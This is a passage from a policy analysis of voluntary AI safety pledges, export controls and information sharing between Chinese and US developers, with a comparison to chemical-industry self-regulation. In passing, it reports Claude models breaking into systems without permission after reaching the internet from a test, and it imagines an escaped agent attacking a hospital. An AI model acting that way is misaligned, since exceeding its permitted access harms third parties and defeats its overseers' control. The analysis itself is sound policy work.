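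Under the listing, anyone sending Zhipu goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu had also received a stricter "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the controls to more foreign-made products, but the published entry for Zhipu's main company has no such footnote. MLex expected the listing to damage business confidence and international cooperation (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025).

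Zhipu's forecast has held up fairly well. The company went public in Hong Kong, kept releasing strong models and trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, according to Graylin and colleagues. The US export-control listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu, not whether they may use its models, so Hugging Face was free to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it had suffered. Nobody knows how much better Zhipu's models would be if it could buy US technology freely.

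Zhipu missed its deadline for publishing a safety framework, which came 25 days after the listing. The sanctions are a poor excuse, because writing a framework requires no US technology. MiniMax and 01.AI, which the January notice did not name, also missed the deadline.

The listing may still have made the pledge less attractive to other Chinese developers, since signing had earned Zhipu no visible goodwill in Washington. When Graylin and colleagues visited China's main AI conference in July 2026, the request they heard most often was for removal from US sanctions and control lists. Graylin suggests a conditional, reversible trial in which Washington takes a few non-sensitive companies off the lists. Sceptics reply that the United States would give up real capability in return for goodwill. Even an excellent safety framework would not address the stated ground for Zhipu's listing, which was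 military.

### What signatories may tell each other

The companies affirm in the preamble to the Seoul commitments that they will "work toward information sharing". Suppose a US signatory discovers that its new model can take over company networks by a method nobody had anticipated, suspects that Zhipu's next model could do the same, and wants to warn Zhipu. The table gives a rough guide to the legal obstacles to sharing such a warning in each direction, based on the US rules in force and the export controls China proposed in October 2026.

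| Information | From the US company to Zhipu | From Zhipu to the US company |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and test results | Generally free to share | Exempt under the proposal |
| A private warning without technical detail | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Unpublished attack methods or code | Probably needs a licence, which officials presume to refuse | May need a licence, or be banned |
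| Weights of an unreleased model | Probably needs a licence, which officials presume to refuse | Needs a licence if the model is advanced enough |
| Release dates, or a plan to delay together | Competition law | Competition law |

US export rules generally do not cover information that is available to everyone. The company could therefore avoid the licence by publishing its method, but this would also reveal it to attackers. The dangerous details that companies may share only with trusted actors under commitment VII are the hardest to send to Zhipu legally. Sending them through a tester in a third country would not help, because the restrictions also cover re-exports.

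A warning without technical detail is easier to send but may be of limited use, because Zhipu would learn that it should test for something but not how. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that knowing how to test a model for a capability can indirectly help a developer build it. He still thinks the two sides could share fairly high-level information about testing, and that the United States would benefit, because Chinese laboratories test much less for severe risks than US ones.

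Competition law would apply to cooperation between the companies even if the two governments were on good terms. Rivals that exchange launch dates or agree to hold back a product may be restricting competition, whatever their motive. The Seoul commitments mostly avoid this problem because each company sets its own threshold and decides alone whether to stop. Several US laboratories say they would support a joint pause, which is legally riskier, and companies would probably want their governments' approval first.

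A company may disclose its own trade secrets, but its employees need permission to do so. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is likely to make company lawyers cautious about contacts with China, although it concerned commercial theft, not safety. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing AI secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and imposed a 12-month sentence, according to the AP story *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up, the incubator that had funded it and three related companies.

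US developers can exchange safety information more easily among themselves, mainly through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through the Forum. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signatories of the Seoul Commitments. No Chinese company is known to have joined since.

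### Accusations of copying

US laboratories also accuse Chinese developers of training models on their systems' answers without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Anthropic and MiniMax have both signed the Seoul commitments.

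Developers routinely use this technique, distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over permission, and outsiders cannot check the account records. China's government rejects the broader charge that its companies depend on stolen technology. In October 2026 its commerce ministry credited their progress to basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry was responding to the sanctions in the Ding case, not directly to Anthropic.

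Distillation does not breach the Seoul commitments, which contain no rule against training on a competitor's outputs. But suspicion of distillation makes it harder for signatories to check the safety of each other's models, because thoroughly testing a closed model takes many unusual questions, as distilling it does. If MiniMax tested Claude's safeguards this way, Anthropic would have good reason to block the account. Anthropic, by contrast, can test Zhipu's open models on its own computers without asking.

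### China proposes its own controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that officials described the proposal as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

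Some of the proposals address dangers that the Seoul signatories also worry about. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Other proposals protect China's technological position. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

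- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

California's SB 53 uses almost the same computing threshold. A developer in California has to publish information about a model that exceeds it, while a developer in China would need permission to transfer the technology for such a model abroad.

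荣 traces part of the policy to Manus, a Chinese agent developer that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft would give officials clearer grounds to intervene before such a deal.

Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Of four leading models that 荣 discusses, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt because their weights are public. The controls would cover the fourth, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, because it is closed and has more than two trillion parameters.

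The exemption is less clear for a model whose weights are not yet public. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a first release might need approval. If so, China would gain a way to block open-weight releases that its filing system does not provide. Officials could use it to stop the release of a dangerous model or to keep a commercially valuable one in China. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

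The rules would also affect outside testing, which commitment I encourages. Zhipu could probably let British testers question an unreleased model through a programming interface, but it might need a licence to give them a copy to run themselves. Testers with a copy can examine a model more closely, such as by checking how easily someone could retrain it to stop refusing requests. The US government's Fable 5 order went further in one respect, treating even a foreigner's chat with a model as an export.

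The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement and must keep doing so until final rules take effect.

### Chips and safety testing

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips for years, and in November 2026 it extended the limits to chips that Chinese companies rent. These companies had been using hardware they could not import by buying computing time from data centres in other countries. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up in China.

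Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that US limits on chip exports make AI less safe. They said a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners. Several argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips. The developers' engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware, which practitioners described as roughly two generations behind.

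BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, defends the new rule on national-security grounds, saying that remote computing must not become a way around existing limits on sensitive technology. The limits can also be defended on safety grounds. AsiaOne credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, and a smaller lead would give defenders less time to prepare for open models such as GLM-5.2.

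The Chinese developers' argument holds to some extent for tests that need a lot of computing power, such as large automated searches for ways round a model's safeguards, but it only weakly explains the gaps in Zhipu's record. Some useful tests need little computing power, such as the British government's simulated attack on a company network, and publishing a threshold needs none. More chips would not necessarily lead to more testing either, because Zhipu could use them to train a more capable model instead. xAI can buy the best US chips, yet it scored below Zhipu in the Future of Life Institute's summer index.

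Beijing is partly responsible for the chip shortage. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, points out in the ChinaTalk discussion that Chinese regulators have stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, because the regulators feared giving Washington leverage.

Graylin and colleagues report that the most advanced Chinese models still rely largely on US-designed chips rented through partners abroad. In the summer, before the November rule, Graylin judged that the controls were placing a real burden on Chinese laboratories but that further tightening would achieve less and do more damage to trust. If the new rule works as intended, that burden will grow, and a Chinese signatory will have to decide whether to cut back on training or on testing.

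### What the governments have agreed

The two governments have been negotiating about AI while restricting each other's companies. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, as part of an earlier dialogue that ended with the change of US president. Donald Trump's administration at first dismissed AI safety as a topic. According to Gewirtz, it changed its mind after Anthropic briefed officials on what Claude Mythos Preview could do.

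| 2026 | Event | What the governments put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing | China announces an AI dialogue; the United States issues no matching statement |
| September | Officials hold a first round of talks, and Xi visits Washington | Both governments publish short texts on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | No written terms for the "joint guardrails" that Trump mentions |

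The clearest result came in September. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. They establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, provide for another exchange by or in November, and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The quoted passages do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify how the receiving government should respond. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's separate account of the talks adds that the two sides can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

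*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump had meanwhile been rejecting AI guardrails in public. But in November, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI must always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America did not find that agreement in any of the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

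The talks have not stopped the restrictions. Within a month of the September agreement, the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and China proposed its export controls. According to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry condemned the US order and, in the same statement, called on Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue. Both governments evidently think they can impose restrictions and hold talks at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union also remained adversaries when they agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent naval incidents. Graylin and colleagues report that speakers at the Shanghai conference proposed a similar arrangement for AI, with a common vocabulary for incidents, a standard form for reporting them and mutual recognition of tests.

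Even before the May summit, Sheehan had low expectations of a hotline and wanted technical staff to discuss testing instead. It is unclear who those staff would be. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who can evaluate a model lack the authority to make decisions about it, while the agencies with that authority lack the expertise. CAISI, for instance, cannot block a release, and its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes that does not test models collectively.

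Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants third parties to have such knowledge. Hacking is harder to discuss, since each government may want the capability for itself.

### Companies at the edge of the talks

The published September passages neither give companies a role nor mention the Seoul commitments. The best-documented company involvement is social. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies signed the Seoul commitments, were expected at the September state dinner for Xi. Asia Society thinks any serious agreement would need a way for the laboratories to contribute, because they have most of the expertise.

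If an agent built on Zhipu's model escaped and attacked a US hospital, Zhipu would have to tell a Chinese agency, which would decide whether to use the incident channel. A US official would then have to decide which hospitals and developers to inform, and how much to tell them. A warning from OpenAI about an attack on a Chinese hospital would pass through the same stages in reverse. Either government could withhold a warning, for instance because the details would reveal a flaw that its own hackers were using. Zhipu and OpenAI could save time by contacting each other directly, but they would first need to work out how much technical detail their countries' export laws allow them to share.

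## Later pledges: which companies signed together and which apart

Developers have signed at least five other AI pledges since the Seoul summit. None of the five is known to have signatories from both China and the United States.

| Pledge | Date | US signers | Chinese signers | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024, with four more companies in February 2025 | 11 companies | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Companies report on themselves |
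| Chinese industry commitments | 24 December 2024 | None | 17 companies, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | A state think tank asked companies what they had done |
| EU code of practice | First signers listed 1 August 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter | None known | The European Commission monitors signers |
| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | Full list unclear | Unclear | None reported |
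| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None | External auditors and a committee of each company's board |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

The Chinese industry commitments and the White House accord were domestic projects, so their lack of foreign signatures is weak evidence of whether companies would still sign pledges with foreign companies. The EU code and the Paris Call are better evidence because companies from several countries signed both.

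### The Chinese industry commitments and the Seoul text

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese industry commitments alongside Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud business and eight others. Moonshot did not sign, but the Chinese commitments still cover far more of China's leading developers than the Seoul commitments do.

Singer finds some identical language in the two texts and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The English translation of the China AI Industry Alliance text contains six commitments, which compare with Seoul as follows:

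| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Give people inside the company the job and the resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-team models before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Set them, explain them and give examples of intolerable risk | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
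| A model that is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | No rule |
| Outside evaluation | Consider it where appropriate | No rule |
| Data | No separate rule | Guard training data against tampering; encrypt operational data and restrict access |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights | Test systems for weaknesses regularly and plan for incidents |
| Open weights | No separate rule | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
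| Public information | Publish a safety framework and report on models | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |

The baselines are the closest Chinese equivalent to thresholds, but companies do not have to publish them, and the Chinese commitments do not specify what should happen when a model exceeds one. Under them, the hypothetical Beijing company whose second model passed its threshold could record the result, add some safeguards and release the model without publicly defending a higher threshold.

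The two pledges also focus testing on different risks. Singer writes that both promise red-teaming for severe threats, but the Chinese text never mentions models that help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. For large models, it prioritizes understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could meet this commitment by checking whether its chatbot gives sound medical advice. The closest the text comes to addressing loss of control is a promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

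The Chinese commitments are broader in other respects. They apply to AI models in general, so a company such as 01.AI cannot avoid them by arguing that it no longer builds frontier models. They cover a model's whole life cycle, including development. They also address open weights, which matters a great deal for companies such as Zhipu and DeepSeek. However, the phrase "appropriate safety measures" could mean anything from a warning in the documentation to a delayed release.

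### State backing and the first follow-up

The China AI Industry Alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, MIIT, and closely with CAICT, the ministry's research academy. Through this link, the domestic pledge gained an organisation that asked companies what they had done, which the Seoul commitments lack. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed, how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It wanted to use the answers to compile best practices for the industry.

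CAICT, a state think tank, also pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged the Chinese signatories to share their own methods for evaluating risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed a separate pledge and not the Seoul commitments, but CAICT was still showing them how two US companies that signed at Seoul managed severe risks.

Concordia AI took the follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious, but noted that the commitments had no binding enforcement. CAICT asked for information but did not inspect anyone. MIIT's backing does not mean that the CAC, which decides whether a chatbot can launch, will treat the commitments as requirements.

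Singer had hoped that the domestic pledge would lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. He pointed out that China often starts its own project before joining a similar international one. For instance, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments about six weeks after signing the domestic pledge, but the larger Chinese companies did not, and no other Chinese company is known to have joined since.

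### Did DeepSeek stay out in July 2025?

Observers disagree about what happened next. In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China in international AI safety discussions, presented the commitments again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to AI Frontiers, the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round.

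A critic of that commentary replied that there had been no second round to sign. The critic described the new document as the alliance's plan for future work and argued that companies could hardly have signed up to tasks nobody had started. The critic added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were implementing the original commitments.

If AI Frontiers is right, DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, declined to promise more just as the commitments turned towards severe risks. If the critic is right, DeepSeek did what it had promised and explained it in public, which is more than Zhipu did with its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. The critic's account would explain why some names are missing, but it does not show how detailed the companies' disclosures were. Either way, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it was backing away from safety promises,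 and the risk policy it published in December 2026 is evidence that it was not.

Chinese organisations were working on thresholds by then, but outside the companies' pledge. The association's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework with Concordia AI for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers describes the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks. The laboratory had signed neither pledge, but its framework gave Chinese developers without one a domestic example to copy, as well as the US ones.

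### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six US companies signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House accord. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had also signed at Seoul but did not sign the accord.

The accord came after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic alone had described four cases of Claude models getting into systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

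- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
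- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord goes further on outside checks than the Seoul commitments, which only ask companies to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. But according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" and does not have to judge whether they are strict enough. If the Californian company set its alarm to go off only when a model took control of 15 of the 20 simulated networks, the auditor could confirm that the alarm worked, and the company would have met this part of the accord.

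None of the four layers sets a risk level at which a company must stop, or requires it to publish the auditor's findings. Commitment IV therefore remains the stricter promise for all six companies, even though some have since weakened their own frameworks.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a voluntary statement of principles, and Trump predicted that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which might help them notice when one of them falls short, but no Chinese developer will be at those meetings.

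Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

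Critics doubted that self-policing would be enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does little about international competition because it places no obligations on Chinese developers.

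The US accord and the Chinese industry commitments each have the backing of the companies' own government, include no fines, and make someone inside each company responsible for safety. Neither sets a common limit on risk. A company from one country could probably meet most of the other country's pledge without changing its models. But neither pledge gives a rival abroad a way to check whether a company has complied.

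### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gave companies from both countries a clearer opportunity to sign together. French President Emmanuel Macron announced it on 9 November 2026 after a meeting of about 50 government leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them on video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on.

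No Chinese company appears on either of two official lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Canadian page says the declaration remains open to new endorsements, which explains the added governments but not the missing company.

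In the declaration, companies that develop frontier models promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and to build ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Governments, researchers and developers agree to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents.

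These are useful additions to the Seoul commitments, which contain no shared format for results and no alert system. A standard format would make it easier to compare a test by the Californian company with one by the Beijing company, if both took part. The shutdown promise would be less effective for an open-weight developer, which cannot switch off downloaded copies. The declaration states that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but it only calls on developers to acknowledge that dealing with this is important.

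*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak. Because the text has no such limits and no penalties, signing it would have placed little burden on a Chinese company. It also refers to standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so a Chinese signatory could probably have followed Chinese standards, much as the Seoul commitments allow.

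Chinese companies may be absent because the organisers didn't invite them, or because they were reluctant to join a declaration that their government had not signed. The US government didn't sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed anyway, but Google and Meta did not. The Paris Call is therefore evidence that the Seoul group has shrunk on both the Chinese and US sides.

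### The New Delhi commitments

The evidence from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 is thinner. Indian companies and global frontier developers signed two voluntary promises there, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Their subject is mostly different from Seoul's, though Fortune (2026) called them safety commitments. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, signatories would collect evidence on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on matters such as jobs, and would improve the testing of models in different languages and settings.

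It is unclear whether any Chinese company signed. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes a limited Chinese presence at the summit and more visible delegations from the United States and its allies. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance intended to counter Chinese AI. Any Chinese company that did sign would have promised nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or stopping a dangerous model.

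### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign.

Most of the leading US developers signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is closest to the Seoul commitments. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are not known to have signed either.

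The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, which should make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Trump administration criticised the code and accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign. The Chinese companies passed up the advantages of signing, perhaps because they had less business in Europe to protect or did not want to share a safety framework with European officials.

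Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Zhipu and OpenAI therefore have the same duties if they offer similar models there. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Releasing the weights openly exempts a developer from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties.

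Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are the closest thing to a common penalty for Chinese and US companies, and they need no agreement between Beijing and Washington. In the game with two developers, a common penalty was necessary when a head start was worth a lot.

But the Act's reach depends on a company's business in Europe. As with California's SB 53, enforcement would be harder against a Chinese developer that has no local office and gives its weights away. The Commission could restrict the model's sale, but copies would still circulate. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a dangerous model that Zhipu or OpenAI uses only internally.

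### Proposals to slow down together

The other way for developers to make a common promise would be to agree directly to slow down. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would support a pause if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, verifiably paused too. The idea became more prominent in the autumn. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said on 29 September that his company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before over safety concerns.

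OpenAI's decision to halt its rollout did not depend on a Chinese rival doing the same, but a longer slowdown probably would. US companies would need a way to verify that the rival had slowed down, and their government showed little interest in providing one. On the day of the White House accord, Trump said the AI race had no second place. He said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Amodei said after the meeting that the companies needed to work together to "win safely".

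On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal. According to The Next Web, they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before its models could pass a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

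A common limit would fill the largest gap in the Seoul commitments, but setting one requires a measure that works for all the laboratories' models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that come next in a text, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

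Perplexity is simple to calculate and does not depend on a company's opinion of what is dangerous, but laboratories would still have to agree on how to measure it. Models split text differently, so a fair comparison has to count by character or some other common unit. The text must also be new to every model, and a model trained mainly on Chinese might do worse on an English text than its general ability would suggest.

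Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the measure, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability jumped after it practised finding vulnerabilities, illustrates the first problem. Such practice can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might not have caught the change.

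It is unclear if any Chinese developer has responded to either company. A Chinese developer considering the proposal would have reason to worry about verification. Anthropic can measure the perplexity of Zhipu's open models itself after release, but Zhipu would have to trust Anthropic's published figures or an outside evaluator with access to Claude.

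## Evidence from industry pledges in other sectors

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and DNA suppliers have made voluntary safety pledges. Some are decades old, so researchers have had time to check whether members behaved differently from companies that made no pledge. Two of these schemes have both Chinese and US members.

### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In October 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

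The programme had more than 100 management practices, but like the Seoul commitments it let each company set its own targets and report on its own progress. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had not expelled any company for falling short.

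King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. US law already required plants to report their toxic emissions, so figures existed from before the programme and for companies outside it. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to join. After joining, they reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some of the analyses they did so more slowly. The finding of slower improvement is less certain because it lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse at the start.

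Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could therefore truthfully say that it had cut pollution after joining, even if the programme had no effect. Similarly, AI companies that improved their safety practices after Seoul may not have done so because of the commitments.

King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership as cover, since outsiders could not easily tell a member that made an effort from one that didn't. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme. If that was because the public felt reassured, companies could also benefit from the programme without running safer plants.

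### Responsible Care and accidents

A later study of the same programme was much more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined serious accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership reduced accidents at member plants by 69.3 per cent, or about three a year for every 100 plants.

The raw figures obscure this because they show more accidents at member plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 elsewhere). But companies with riskier plants might have been keener to join. To account for that, the researchers used a rule that forced plants to cut certain air pollutants. The rule made companies more likely to join, because the programme also asked for less pollution and companies that had to cut it anyway gave up little by joining. It would not affect accidents directly, because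 equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does not stop workers falling or tanks exploding.

The result depends on that reasoning being right. It was also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a fairly weak standard, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter as large.

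The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explains that preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and that managers can do a good deal to prevent them by paying attention. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and companies got little in return where the law did not limit the pollutant. Under the programme, chief executives had to sign a yearly safety report and face their peers at regional meetings. That pressure was apparently enough to make them work on preventing accidents, which was already in their interest.

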